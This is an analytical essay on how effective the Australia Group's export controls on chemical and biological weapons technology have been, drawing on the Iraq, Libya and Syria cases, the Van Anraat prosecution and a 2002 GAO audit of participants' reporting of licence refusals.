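# How well has the Australia Group worked? Assessments of its export controls on chemical and biological weapons technology

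## What does the Australia Group do, and what would count as success?

The Australia Group is an informal arrangement in which 42 states and the European Union coordinate their controls on exports that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Most of these items are dual-use, which means that a pesticide factory or vaccine laboratory needs them but a weapons programme could use them too. Rather than ban the trade, the participants agree on a list of goods that exporters may ship only with a government licence, and they tell one another when they refuse a licence. All 42 states belong to the two treaties that ban these weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention (in force since 1975) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (since 1997), but the Group itself has no treaty, charter or legal force. Australia chairs it permanently and runs a small secretariat from its foreign ministry.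 The participants meet once a year, usually in Paris, and decide by consensus.

### Why governments founded it

In November 1983 Iran complained to the United Nations that Iraq was using chemical weapons in the war the two countries had fought since 1980. The Secretary-General sent four specialists, from Sweden, Spain, Australia and Switzerland, who spent six days in Iran the following March. In the United Nations' *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984), they concluded unanimously that chemical weapons in the form of aerial bombs had been used in the areas they inspected. They identified mustard gas, which blisters the skin and damages the lungs, and the nerve agent tabun, but could not determine how widely either had been used. Iranian soldiers had told them of Iraqi aircraft, but the specialists did not say in their conclusions who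 had used the weapons.

Several governments reacted in April 1984 by requiring licences for exports of certain precursors, the chemicals from which a chemical weapons agent can be made. According to the Australia Group's *Background Paper*, they had very clear evidence by then that Iraq had obtained much of its material from the international chemical industry. In May, however, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 1984) wrote in a fact sheet that it was still uncertain whether Iraq's supplies were domestic or foreign.

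The new licensing rules differed from country to country, and buyers soon tried to get around them. In April 1985, Australia therefore proposed that the governments compare and align their rules. The governments first met in Brussels that June.

Fifteen states founded the Group together with the European Commission. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) reports that membership grew to 30 states by 1996 and 40 by 2007, and that only Mexico (2013) and India (2018) have joined since. Many of the new members were European, including five that joined in the early 2000s so that the Group would cover every EU member at the time. The chair's latest statement still puts membership at 42 states and the EU (Australia Group 2026).

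The range of controlled goods grew as well. According to the timeline in *Australia Group (AG)*, a page by the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, in 1989 the Group only suggested that participants control the 50 chemicals on its "warning list". They took up biological weapons in 1990. In 1991 they agreed to control all 50 chemicals and added lists of organisms and biological equipment. The Group now keeps five common control lists, which cover precursors, chemical manufacturing equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The equipment lists also cover related software and technology.

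In June 2002 the participants adopted written guidelines. The Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* identifies two provisions as the most important. Under the no-undercut policy, a participant consults the government that refused an export before approving a similar one. A catch-all control lets a government require a licence for an unlisted item that may serve a weapons programme. At the same meeting the participants extended controls to intangible transfers, meaning know-how sent by email, phone or fax, and widened their focus to include terrorists as well as states.

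*20 Years of Australia Group Cooperation* (2005), an anniversary booklet from Romania's National Agency for Export Controls, lists the catch-all rule among the extra provisions for participants. The rule has since moved to the main text of the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), which adherents also accept. An adherent is a state outside the Group that has formally declared it will follow the guidelines and lists.

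### One licence application, step by step

The Group does little of this itself, as a hypothetical case illustrates. A manufacturer in a participating state receives an order for a chemical reactor vessel of a type on the equipment list. The buyer, a trading company abroad, says the vessel will go to a pesticide plant.

The manufacturer needs a licence because national law requires one. The Group's list does not bind companies until a government copies it into its own rules. For instance, participants agreed on list changes in Bratislava in February 2020, but these did not bind American exporters until 17 June, when the US licensing office's rule adding them to American regulations took effect (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020).

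A national licensing officer now weighs the application. The guidelines suggest considering the recipient state's chemical activities, whether the stated use makes sense for this equipment, whether the trading company can authenticate the final user, and whether that user has diverted goods before. The officer should refuse if the evidence points to a weapons programme or a significant risk of diversion. But the decision remains each government's "sole and sovereign judgment", so the Group can neither order a refusal nor overturn an approval. Two honest officers could judge the same file differently.

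If the trading company cannot produce a credible certificate from the pesticide plant and the officer turns the application down, the government should send the other participants a denial notification so that they know about the attempt. Again, the government decides whether to do so.

Governments sometimes stop a sale without formally refusing it. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002), an audit by the investigative arm of the US Congress, describes how Australia, France and Japan informally discouraged exporters from applying when a refusal seemed likely. The manufacturer still loses the sale, but the government has no refusal to report, so the next country the buyer tries gets no warning.

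The buyer then places the same order in another participating state. Officers there find the notification and must consult the first government before they grant a licence. They may still approve the sale after consulting. There is no vote or appeal, and no penalty if they fail to consult.

The duty also covers only equipment with the same or similar specifications going to the same consignee, so a buyer can avoid it by ordering through a newly registered company unless an officer spots the connection. It lapses when the refusal expires. GAO found that participants do not report the licences they approve, so the first government may never learn that the vessel was shipped.

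A careful buyer might ask for a vessel just outside the listed specification. A government can still stop this sale with its catch-all control, but the no-undercut policy explicitly excludes catch-all refusals. The Australia Group only encourages participants to exchange information about them. The broadest control therefore has the weakest backing from other governments, which seems to me a gap that buyers who know the lists well could exploit.

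### What success could mean

The least demanding measure of success is whether an item was denied. The first refusal in the invented case would count as a success, even if the buyer found a vessel elsewhere within a month. To delay a programme, governments must withhold something it cannot quickly replace or do without. They may raise the programme's costs without delaying it, because a rich state can pay middlemen and carry on. They may also lower its quality, if it settles for older equipment or a less efficient production route.

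If success is measured by detection, an attempt that officials catch counts for more than one that a buyer is too nervous to make, because a government can learn from a suspicious application who is trying to buy what. The last possible measure is adoption of the Group's standards by states outside it. Three states have declared adherence so far, and others use the lists without declaring it. Adoption affects a weapons programme only if those states also enforce the rules.

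The participants have claimed several of these results. In its *Background Paper*, the Australia Group concedes that effectiveness "cannot be established in an absolute manner", but says its measures have clearly raised the cost of acquiring chemical weapons and in some cases forced programmes to use less efficient production routes. It adds, more cautiously, that in other cases the cost may have risen so far that a state did not pursue its interest, but it names no states.

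GAO repeated much of this with little support. In the audit's summary, it wrote that the Group "has helped raise the costs" of a chemical weapons capability, but in the body it wrote only that the Group "may have" done so, citing experts and the regimes' own public statements. GAO named Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, South Africa and Taiwan as places where the parallel arrangement on missiles helped end programmes, but for the Australia Group it referred only to "some countries of concern".

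None of the governments the auditors contacted had explicit criteria for judging effectiveness. Some officials suggested looking at the quality and speed of information exchange, the strength of the no-undercut policy, the number of participants and their compliance. These are sensible measures of how well the group operates, but a determined weapons programme might still buy what it needs even if the group did well on all of them.

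Another proposal was to treat criticism from proliferators as a sign that the controls are having an effect. This sign is hard to use because legitimate importers can make the same complaint as weapons builders. States in the Non-Aligned Movement have long objected that the Group obstructs the peaceful exchange promised in the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Why the results are hard to measure

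Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to measuring success. Brockmann notes that participants share their export denials in strict confidence, partly because the notices rest on assessments of who might be building weapons. Even a published count would be hard to interpret, since a high number could reflect strict officers or many attempts, while a low one could mean that buyers have given up, that they have gone elsewhere, or that officials are approving applications too easily.

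Deterrence is the strongest effect the Group could have, and also the one least likely to leave evidence. If a procurement agent looks at the lists and decides not to try, there is no application to refuse. If a government decides that a programme would cost too much, there may be no programme for a historian to find. We can therefore infer little from a lack of evidence about whether the Group has deterred anyone.

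It is also hard to tell how much of a programme's delay export controls caused. Officials told GAO that nobody could assess such regimes separately from treaties and national enforcement, and that proving them effective would mean showing that the world would be worse off without them. Suppose a programme took six years to reach a goal its managers had expected to reach in four. Bombing may have destroyed a plant, sanctions may have cut off foreign currency, and inspectors may have removed equipment. Its own engineers may also have been too optimistic. Export controls deserve credit only for the part of the two-year delay that would not have happened if governments had approved every licence and everything else had stayed the same.

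Even that part is not entirely the Group's doing. Governments began licensing precursors in April 1984, more than a year before the Brussels meeting, and would presumably have continued without the Group. The Group's contribution is whatever common lists, shared denials and consultation added to those uneven national controls. I know of no source that measures that contribution directly.

Some cases come closer to a test of export controls than others. For Iraq, the most useful years run from 1984 to August 1990. Export controls were in place throughout, and the UN Security Council imposed its near-total trade embargo only at the end. But Iraq was at war for more than half of that period, which gave its government strong reasons to pay almost any price for controlled goods.

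### Which evidence deserves most weight

Inspectors' records come first, because inspectors can check a claim against objects and documents. The 1984 mission shows both the strength and the limits of such work. For mustard gas, the specialists watched Iranian volunteers draw liquid from an unexploded bomb, then carried samples to two laboratories in different countries, which agreed on the result. For tabun, they had to rely on liquid that Iranian forces had collected, and the authorities could not bring them fragments of the bomb in time. The laboratories agreed again, and the patients' symptoms fitted a nerve agent, but the link between sample and weapon was weaker. A good inspection record lets readers see such differences. For export controls, the ideal evidence would be a purchasing file showing a refused order and what the programme did next.

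States' declarations can cover far more, since a government knows what it bought and from whom, but it may have reasons to conceal this. In June 2026 the Australia Group welcomed a May report on a significant discovery in Syria of munitions, chemicals and equipment that the former government had never declared. A declaration is more credible when inspectors have checked it or when it embarrasses the state that made it.

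Court files are weaker evidence than declarations about a whole programme, but they are often stronger evidence about a single shipment because prosecutors must produce contracts, invoices and witnesses that defence lawyers can challenge. However, trials involve only people who were caught, and they usually decide whether the exporter was guilty without examining whether the goods made any difference.

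Expert opinion is most useful when the expert explains how a particular export refusal affected a particular programme. The general verdicts in the 2002 audit include no such explanation. They also appear alongside the regimes' own statements, so they should not count as fully independent confirmation.

The Group's own statements are the best source for its rules and membership but the weakest evidence of its effect. In the foreword to a 2005 booklet by Romania's National Agency for Export Controls, the Group's chair, Peter Shannon, offered growth from 15 to 38 states as evidence of success. That growth shows that governments wanted to join, not that the Group's controls worked. The booklet also says that the 1984 UN mission found that Iraq had used chemical weapons, but the mission's specialists had not concluded this. A later mission, in 1986, did name Iraqi forces. The Group's statements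 are more credible when they go against its interests, as when it concedes that export licensing alone cannot be a complete barrier in the longer term, because it has no obvious reason to understate its record.

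## Did the early controls slow Iraq and Libya?

Iraq comes closest to having such a purchasing file. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors collected contracts, shipping papers and bank records, and questioned Iraqis from senior managers down to truck drivers. They checked the answers against what foreign suppliers told them. UNMOVIC, the UN commission that took over the inspections in 1999, later published much of what the inspectors learned.

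UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005) counts more than 200 foreign suppliers of major technology, equipment or materials for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes between the mid-1970s and 1990. Only some of the suppliers knew what Iraq wanted the goods for. About 80 branches of foreign banks took part in the transactions. Iraq bought about 95% of its chemical weapons precursors abroad.

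Iraq's programme imported so much that export controls should have hindered it, and UNMOVIC concluded that they did. It wrote that measures by Australia Group members, the parallel arrangement on missiles and other states "significantly affected" all three programmes in the late 1980s. *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, a longer UNMOVIC chapter, attributes shortages of precursors and chemical equipment largely to new controls in the countries where Iraq preferred to buy.

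This is the most authoritative assessment in the controls' favour, but it relies on Iraq's own account. UNMOVIC wrote the longer chapter from Iraq's 2002 declaration, and the shorter version presents the effect as something Iraq had acknowledged. Iraq had some reason to emphasise its shortages, because it was trying to persuade inspectors that it had little left to hide. UNMOVIC also did not estimate how many months Iraq lost or how many tonnes it failed to make.

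### Iraq bought early and kept buying

The controls came too late to stop Iraq from building a chemical arsenal. The first national licensing rules dated from April 1984. According to UNMOVIC's *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006), Iraq built several production plants between 1981 and 1983. By the end of 1984 it had made hundreds of tonnes of agent and given its forces several thousand filled munitions.

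The controls also did not stop the programme from growing. Iraq declared that it made about 3,850 tonnes of agent between 1981 and 1991. Even if the "hundreds of tonnes" made through 1984 were as much as 900, Iraq made more than three-quarters of the total after that year. Output might have been higher without controls, but nobody has shown by how much.

Two parts of Iraq's production record have explanations other than export controls. Iraq declared no large-scale production in 1989, but its war with Iran had ended by then and it had less need for the weapons. The agents it made during the war were too poor in quality to store as reserves, but UNMOVIC traced this problem to technological barriers that Iraq had already failed to overcome by 1984, when export licensing had barely begun.

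The stocks that inspectors found after the Gulf War are also evidence against a general shortage. Between 1991 and 1994 they supervised the destruction of more than 3,000 tonnes of precursors, and in 1997 they identified another 275 tonnes that Iraq had kept back. UNMOVIC's account of shortages may still be correct, because a plant can stand idle for lack of one chemical even if it has plenty of others. Part of the stock may even have been a response to the controls, since Iraq bought excessive quantities of some items because it expected tighter restrictions.

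After 1988 Iraq also started several projects to make critical precursors at home, evidently to depend less on imports, but the Gulf War interrupted them. If the projects had succeeded, foreign export controls would have affected the programme much less, so any delay the controls caused was probably temporary.

### How one middleman replaced Iraq's suppliers

UNMOVIC gives several reasons why goods kept reaching Iraq. Iraqi agencies posed as civilian buyers, for instance in the oil industry, and bought through chains of brokers who could supply false certificates naming a user in another country. Through these chains alone, Iraq obtained more than 1,000 tonnes of precursors, including several hundred tonnes on a single false certificate. When one government tightened its rules, Iraq turned to companies in countries that had no such rules or had not fully applied them. It also tried to buy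 foreign firms outright to get their technology.

Tucker (2008), in *Trafficking Networks for Chemical Weapons Precursors*, used Dutch and American court records to reconstruct the dealings of two middlemen. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, supplied Iraq, and Peter Walaschek, a German, arranged shipments to Iran. Van Anraat dealt in thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor that manufacturers also use in inks and textile dyes.

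All of Iraq's thiodiglycol suppliers except Frans van Anraat stopped deliveries during 1984, according to The Hague District Court's judgment BR5088 (2010). The court did not say why, but the timing fits the new licensing rules. Van Anraat delivered at least 1,116 tonnes in 20 consignments between mid-1985 and February 1988. The appeal summary in International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat* describes him as Iraq's only supplier of the chemical after 1984. He bought it in the United States and Japan, both founding participants in the Group.

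The controls probably drove away the original sellers, and Iraq may have gone some months without a delivery. But a single trader then supplied Iraq for almost three years, using companies in several countries.

The court's figures also suggest that the controls came late. It accepted that Iraq imported 3,225 tonnes of thiodiglycol during the 1980s. If Van Anraat was the sole supplier after 1984 and supplied 1,116 tonnes, about two-thirds of the total must have arrived earlier. An expert's report put his supply at 1,400 tonnes, in which case more than half would still have arrived earlier.

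UNMOVIC says that buying through chains of middlemen raised final prices significantly, but Van Anraat's own share was modest. Dutch prosecutors estimated his profit on thiodiglycol at about €1.09 million, or less than €1,000 a tonne, and his lawyer argued that he had earned only $300,000 to $400,000 on all his chemicals. Other brokers, shippers and banks would have added their charges, but these are small sums for an oil-producing state at war and are unlikely to have changed any Iraqi decision.

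American law already prohibited shipments of such chemicals to Iraq, so the sellers concealed the destination. JTA's *U.S. Firms Linked to Shipment of Lethal Chemicals to Mideast* reported that a Brooklyn company bought 500 tons of thiodiglycol from Alcolac, a Baltimore manufacturer, between November 1987 and March 1988. The cargo left for Antwerp and Rotterdam with papers naming customers in Western Europe. Much of it went on to Jordan, and officials believed Iraq was the final buyer. Shipments between participants attracted little suspicion, which made their ports useful to smugglers.

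The same investigation succeeded in stopping one shipment to Iran. An Iranian diplomat in Bonn had arranged three shipments of thiodiglycol from Alcolac. The first two, totalling 90 tons, got through, but US Customs intercepted the third, of 120 tons, replaced the chemical with water and tracked the cargo through Greece, Pakistan and Singapore.

The prosecutions may deter other traders, but punishment came too late to slow either programme during the war. US prosecutors charged Walaschek with supplying Iran, but he was on the run for 21 years before Austrian police caught him, as The Local's *German arms dealer arrested in Austria* (2009) reported. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted Van Anraat of complicity in war crimes. An appeal court raised his sentence to 17 years, and the Supreme Court later cut it by six months.

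Tucker argued in 2008 that trafficking methods had not changed fundamentally since then, although export controls had improved a good deal. Two cases are a small sample, and both involve men whom investigators identified. But Van Anraat supplied at least a third of Iraq's imports of a key precursor, so we can learn a lot about Iraq from his case, though less about smuggling in general.

Licensing decisions weakened the controls too, as well as false papers. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction*, an analysis of American exports to Iraq from 1985 to 1990, describes a "massive breakdown" of controls. It found that the US Commerce Department approved millions of dollars' worth of sensitive equipment knowing that it would end up in missile and other military programmes. Much of its evidence concerns computers and missile technology rather than precursors, but it shows that a working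 licensing office can still approve exports that reach a weapons programme if the government wants the trade.

### The fermenters that never arrived

The best-documented export refusals involve Iraq's biological programme, which was small and started late. A group of scientists began work in 1985 at Iraq's main chemical weapons complex. Late that year, Iraq bought bacterial strains, laboratory equipment and a pilot-scale fermenter (a vessel for growing microorganisms) from foreign suppliers. Licensing apparently caused no difficulty.

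In 1988 Iraq built a dedicated production site in the desert at Al Hakam and tried to import large fermenters and special spray dryers for it. UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* records that both attempts failed because the suppliers could not obtain export licences from their national authorities. Inspectors also found out what the programme did after these refusals.

Iraq's biological weapons programme took equipment from the country's civilian plants. A line of fermenters came from a veterinary vaccine laboratory near Baghdad, and a smaller fermenter from a plant that had made experimental animal feed. According to the most detailed account, UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme*, Iraq removed the vaccine line in November 1988 and first ran it at Al Hakam in February 1989. The smaller fermenter was already producing botulinum toxin there in January.

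The refusals did not prevent Iraq from producing at Al Hakam, and they may not have delayed the first production at all. Iraq finished building the plant in December 1988 and was producing there a month later. UNMOVIC also dates the decision to move the vaccine line to early 1988, so Iraq may have planned to use that line whether or not the foreign fermenters arrived.

The early controls probably limited how much Iraq could produce. In late 1989 Iraq put up a building for a large imported fermenter, which it intended to use to make anthrax. The fermenter was due at about that time under the contract but never came, and Iraq used the building to store bombs. Al Hakam began producing anthrax only in 1990. When the leadership ordered more agent that August, staff had to switch the vaccine line from toxin to anthrax. With the missing fermenter they could presumably have made both at once, perhaps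 several months earlier. UNMOVIC does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the dates.

The lack of dryers seems to have held Iraq back for longer. Iraq told inspectors that its research on drying anthrax made no progress because it could not get a dryer. That is Iraq's own account, but neither the UN inspectors nor the American-led team that searched the country after 2003 found evidence that it had dried agent in bulk.

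Iraq could improvise because it had imported so much legitimate equipment before anyone controlled it. Licensing officers in 1988 could refuse exports of new fermenters, but they had no power over those already in Iraq. The vaccine line, for example, dated from 1983. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq took over another vaccine plant, which a foreign company had finished building in the early 1980s, and used it to make more toxin. UNMOVIC estimates that the whole biological programme cost tens of millions of dollars, against hundreds of millions each for the chemical and missile programmes. A programme of that size could rely largely on the country's civilian laboratories.

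The early controls may also have made Iraq's weapons work harder to detect. The presence of foreign contractors at the chemical weapons complex had helped to expose it and bring about the trade controls. UNMOVIC believes that Iraq learned from this and built Al Hakam without foreign companies. As a result, foreign governments did not identify the site before the Gulf War, and coalition aircraft did not bomb it. But Iraq still had to import the nutrients in which it grew bacteria, and a former supplier's records of those sales helped inspectors force Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had run an offensive programme.

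### How much credit belongs to the Group?

UNMOVIC links these refusals to the Group by stating that the Group's members introduced licensing for chemical and biological equipment "later in the 1980s". But the Nuclear Threat Initiative's timeline dates the Group's biological lists to 1991, three years after the refusals.

The later date is almost certainly right for the common lists. The timeline gives a year for each step, while UNMOVIC covers chemical and biological equipment in one vague phrase, and its expertise was in Iraq's purchases rather than the Group's rules. The two accounts may both be correct, because individual member governments could have required licences for fermenters under their own laws before the Group agreed on a list. In UNMOVIC's more detailed account, suppliers failed to get licences from national authorities, which fits this explanation.

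The Group's biological lists therefore cannot explain the refusals of 1988. Its meetings might have made officials more suspicious of Iraqi orders, or one government might have warned another informally. UNMOVIC deliberately left out the names of the supplier countries and companies, so nobody can tell from the published record whether one government or several refused, or whether they had consulted each other.

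For precursors, the Group's contribution is easier to separate from that of national controls. Iraq's original thiodiglycol suppliers stopped before the Group first met. The Group deserves part of the credit for the later pressure, when participants compared their lists and more of them adopted controls. But participating countries also supplied Van Anraat's chemicals and handled some of the cargo. The findings on Iraq are mostly evidence about national licensing, and only weak evidence about what coordination added.

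### Rabta and the firm that built it

Libya obtained an entire factory, at Rabta, south-west of Tripoli. In 1984 Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, head of the West German chemical company Imhausen, accepted a $150 million contract for the plant, which would supposedly make pharmaceuticals and insecticides. According to Time's *West Germany The Wages of Death*, he admitted at his trial that he soon realised its real purpose was to make nerve gas. He carried on, set up a dummy company in Hong Kong and made $12 million in profit.

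The Group's early work did little to prevent this. Participants concentrated on precursors, but Imhausen was selling a plant and the knowledge of how to build it. Time reported that gaps in West German law limited the charges prosecutors could bring. The company's head received a five-year sentence. The Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case* reported in 1991 that a court had sentenced three more men, one of them to 14 months in prison for helping to design the plant, and that another 12 cases were pending.

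Publicity did more than licensing to disrupt the project. The United States began publicly accusing Libya in late 1988, and reporters traced the West German firms involved. American officials were still releasing new information in early 1990, when *Proliferation Imhausen Rabta affair* (1990) was being finished. That March a mysterious fire broke out at Rabta, and Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, accused the United States and West Germany of sabotage. The Los Angeles Times reported that the fire had destroyed the plant, but the plant survived, and in 2004 Libya asked for permission to convert it to making medicines.

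The scandal led to tighter controls. In 1990 West Germany made it a crime for its citizens to help build chemical weapons abroad. After the revelations about Libya, American customs officers examined chemical exports more closely, which led them to investigate Alcolac. In 1991 the Group's participants turned their warning list into agreed controls. But these reforms came after foreign firms had done most of their work on Rabta.

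### Why Libya ended up with so little

Gaddafi renounced chemical weapons in December 2003, and Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention early in 2004. It declared more than 20 tonnes of mustard gas to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the body that carries out the convention. It also declared more than 1,300 tonnes of precursors and over 3,000 aerial bombs that it had never filled. The government that replaced Gaddafi in 2011 reported a further, smaller stock of mustard gas that the declaration had left out. Even with that addition, Libya's stockpile was a small fraction of the 3,850 tonnes Iraq had produced.

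Jonathan Tucker, who had studied the two middlemen, argued in a 2009 study of Libya's disarmament that sanctions and export controls had proved useful. Libya's declaration only partly supports him. It shows that Libya bought far more precursor than it turned into agent, so a general shortage of chemicals cannot explain the small stockpile. Libya may have lacked one specific precursor, the equipment, or people who could run the plant.

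Weak technical capacity is the obvious rival explanation, but it could also have made export controls more effective, because a country with few chemical engineers and little industry has more trouble replacing what foreign suppliers refuse to sell. When Iraq failed to import fermenters, it could take equipment from a vaccine plant. Libya had much less equipment to take, so the same refusal could have hurt it more.

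The effect of public exposure is harder to separate from that of the controls. After 1989 a European company might have turned down a Libyan order because it feared press coverage, prosecution or the refusal of an export licence. Libya began a second plant in the 1990s, inside a mountain at Tarhuna, and never brought it into production, which is what one would expect if Tucker is right. But UN sanctions were in force for much of the decade, and in 1996 the US defence secretary publicly refused to rule out an attack on the site, so it is unclear which pressure stopped the work.

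Libya decided to disarm for different reasons. It approached Britain in March 2003, as the United States was preparing to invade Iraq, and about nine months of secret talks followed. Gaddafi had reason to fear an attack, and he also wanted an end to the American sanctions that still isolated his country. Western governments could offer to lift those sanctions in return for disarmament, which gave sanctions a role in the bargain that export controls did not have. At most, export controls could have made the offer easier to accept, since Gaddafi was giving up an ageing stock of mustard gas and a plant that had been idle for years.

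## Do participants keep commitments that nobody can enforce, and what does Syria show?

The Australia Group cannot punish a government that ignores its rules, so its controls depend on participants choosing to follow them. The 2002 GAO audit is the most detailed public check on whether they do. Over 13 months, GAO staff examined the Group and three similar arrangements, which cover missiles, nuclear supplies and conventional arms. They read government and intelligence analyses, academic studies and the arrangements' own documents, visited the Group's secretariat in Canberra, and interviewed officials from eight foreign governments.

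The auditors had no access to other countries' licensing records, so they could closely examine only American conduct. They still had to send every request through the State Department, where some offices took months to hand over documents. The audit's most damaging finding about the Group concerns the United States, but other participants may have behaved just as badly.

GAO based its finding that the Group had raised the cost of chemical weapons on experts' opinions, and it did not credit the Group alone. Its audit offers much better evidence about how participants handled information than about what weapons programmes could not obtain.

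### Refusals that other governments never heard about

Between 1996 and 2002 the United States refused 27 licences for items on the Group's lists and did not notify the Group of any of these refusals. Fifteen of the applications were for chemicals that could serve as precursors, and the rest were for other chemical or biological equipment and technology. The destinations included China, India and Syria.

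The State Department argued that it did not have to report these refusals because the government had made them for reasons other than chemical and biological weapons. But the Group's secretariat told GAO that participants should report every refusal of a listed item. The department's own records also weakened its case, since they showed that officials had reviewed 13 of the applications for those weapons concerns. Another five involved buyers whom the United States had named in earlier notifications, so its partners had some warning about those, but they may have had none about the other 22.

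Nobody could settle the disagreement. The government that had failed to report was also the one that decided whether it had been obliged to.

Other participants may have reported even less. GAO found that in each of the four arrangements, between 45% and 65% of members had never reported a refusal. It did not publish a separate figure for the Group, but even 45% would mean about 15 of the 33 states that then took part. Some of them may have had few applications and nothing to refuse.

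Participants also could not check whether others followed the no-undercut policy, because they did not know what exports others had approved. One State Department official told the auditors that members did not need to share their approvals because they were "self-policing" and the policy rested on trust.

The Group also kept its records on paper. Its secretariat sent notifications once a week. When GAO asked the State Department for the Group's documents, officials needed six months to search their filing drawers, but they found the equivalent nuclear records in minutes using an electronic system. A licensing officer would usually need less material than an auditor, but would have to decide much sooner. The chair of one arrangement told GAO that even a month's delay gave a buyer plenty of time to find another supplier.

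Under their catch-all controls, some countries had to prove that an exporter knew for certain that the goods would support a weapons programme, while the United States had to prove only that the exporter knew or suspected it. The US Commerce Department said that even the American standard made cases hard to detect and prosecute.

Unlike the other three arrangements, the Group tried to find out whether members had copied the latest list changes into national law, although it did not record when they had done so.

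The most serious breach in the audit involved the Nuclear Suppliers Group, not the Australia Group. In January 2001 Russia shipped nuclear fuel to India, although 32 of the 34 members at a special meeting of the suppliers group had declared that this would break Russia's commitments. Russia does not belong to the Australia Group, and one government told GAO that this made it easier for the Australia Group to reach consensus. The case shows how little a non-binding arrangement can do when a member defies it, but it does not show that any Australia Group participant has done the same.

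### Did these faults matter?

The State Department replied that GAO had found no shortcomings "of nonproliferation significance". It said that most listed goods reaching weapons programmes came from countries outside the arrangements, and that it knew of no weapons programme that had been able to buy from a member because a list change was slow. GAO answered that nobody tracked how long members took to make the changes, so the department could not show that the delays were harmless.

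As the department said, GAO had not identified any export that reached a chemical weapons programme because a participant did not tell the others about a refusal. But such an export would be very hard to find as long as governments did not share their approvals. One of the department's deputy assistant secretaries had called for more sharing of approvals, but five days later the department wrote that it did not necessarily see the use of it.

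The department also promised to consider GAO's recommendations in a review the president had ordered. *GAO Says Multilateral Export Control Regimes Too Weak* reports that several State Department and White House officials had not heard of this review when Boese asked about it. One American official told him that experience showed the arrangements "are better than nothing".

Officials elsewhere were only a little more enthusiastic. *Strengthening Multilateral Export Controls* (Beck, Craft and colleagues, 2002), a University of Georgia study of the same four arrangements, draws on interviews with officials from 24 countries and a written survey. Most of the officials surveyed said the arrangements were doing an "average" job of meeting their objectives, and 80% said controls had become more effective over the previous ten years.

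These percentages deserve little weight. Beck and colleagues called the response to their survey disappointing and did not publish the number of replies. Many respondents also ran the system they were judging, and they were judging all four arrangements at once. The interviews are more useful because officials volunteered specific complaints. Officials from small states said they could not verify what larger states told them about suspicious buyers, and some suspected that commercial rivalry was behind the warnings.

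The Georgia researchers went further than GAO and recommended replacing all four arrangements with a single body that would not need consensus for every decision, but no such body exists. They also called enforcement the weakest part of the system, because some new members had copied the control lists and then paid little attention to applying them.

Governments have fixed some of the faults since 2002. They moved the catch-all rule into the main guidelines, and they may now adopt list changes faster. Some members once took as long as a year, whereas the United States took about four months in 2020. Beck and colleagues reported that the Group was planning a "virtual information center", which would have replaced some of the paper.

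There is no public sign that participants now share their approvals or have agreed on how to measure effectiveness. The Australia Group chair's June 2026 statement mentions exchanges of case studies and enforcement practice, but no deadline for reporting refusals. The Group works in confidence, so it may have made improvements that outsiders cannot see.

### What British and German firms sold to Syria

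Syria built most of its chemical arsenal while the Group existed. When it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and submitted a confidential list of the countries that had supplied its programme. Britain then searched its files, and the foreign secretary reported the results to Parliament in July 2014.

According to Hague's *Statement on the Historical Role of UK Companies*, British firms exported several hundred tonnes of dimethyl phosphite to Syria in 1983 and several hundred more in 1985. In 1986 they exported several hundred tonnes of trimethyl phosphite, and a smaller quantity of hydrogen fluoride through a third country. All three chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, but Hague judged it likely that Syria had used them to make nerve agents, including sarin.

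Britain did not control the first chemical until July 1985, or the other two until June 1986. Russell-Moyle (2018) wrote in *Priority Markets* that Britain had "approved" the sales, but by Hague's account exporters had not needed approval. Hague gave only the years of the shipments, but if the 1986 shipments left before June, Britain had been in the Group for months without controlling what its firms were selling. Syria also bought the second phosphite after Britain had restricted the first. A buyer trying to get around a short control list would do the same, but there were too few orders to prove that this was Syria's aim.

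Hague's review named no later British export of a listed chemical that had probably reached the weapons programme. This is some evidence that listing worked, at least in Britain, but the government was reviewing its own record.

German firms sold listed chemicals to Syria for much longer, and with licences. In *Exports of Dual-Use Chemicals to Syria*, SIPRI researcher Anthony (2014) counts 98 licences for dual-use chemicals from 1998 to 2011. The buyers said they needed the chemicals to coat metal, etch glass, fluoridate drinking water and make dental products. German officials found these uses plausible. They also consulted intelligence about the buyers and checked whether Germany's partners in the Group had refused similar exports.

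That last check worked only if the partners had reported their refusals. During the first years of these German licences, the United States was refusing exports to Syria without telling the Group. Nobody has shown that the same buyers or chemicals were involved, but a German officer who found no American notification could have wrongly concluded that the United States had not refused a similar export.

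Anthony describes many of the shipments to Syria as small and notes that large-scale weapons production would need tens or hundreds of tonnes of chemicals. But the German licences he lists for hydrogen fluoride total about 200 tonnes. This does not show that Syria diverted any of the chemical, since the licences cover 12 years, some of the quantities are uncertain, and firms do not always ship everything a licence allows. Later German evaluations found no evidence that the goods delivered had contributed to Syria's arsenal. However, if other countries were also approving modest quantities, no participant could see the combined amount, because the Group did not share approvals.

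British officials also kept licensing chemicals for Syria. The Irish Times' *UK approved several chemical exports to Syria* reported that five licences between 2004 and 2010 covered more than 4,000 kg of sodium fluoride. The business secretary, Vince Cable, said there was no evidence that it was used in weapons. The foreign minister spoke in Parliament of goods "if they were exported", so it is unclear how much arrived.

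In January 2012, when Syria was already in civil war, Britain approved two more licences, for sodium fluoride and potassium fluoride. The stated purpose was to finish aluminium for showers and window frames. The EU banned such exports to Syria in June, and Britain revoked the licences in July. The UK government said that the chemicals had never left and that this "shows that the system works".

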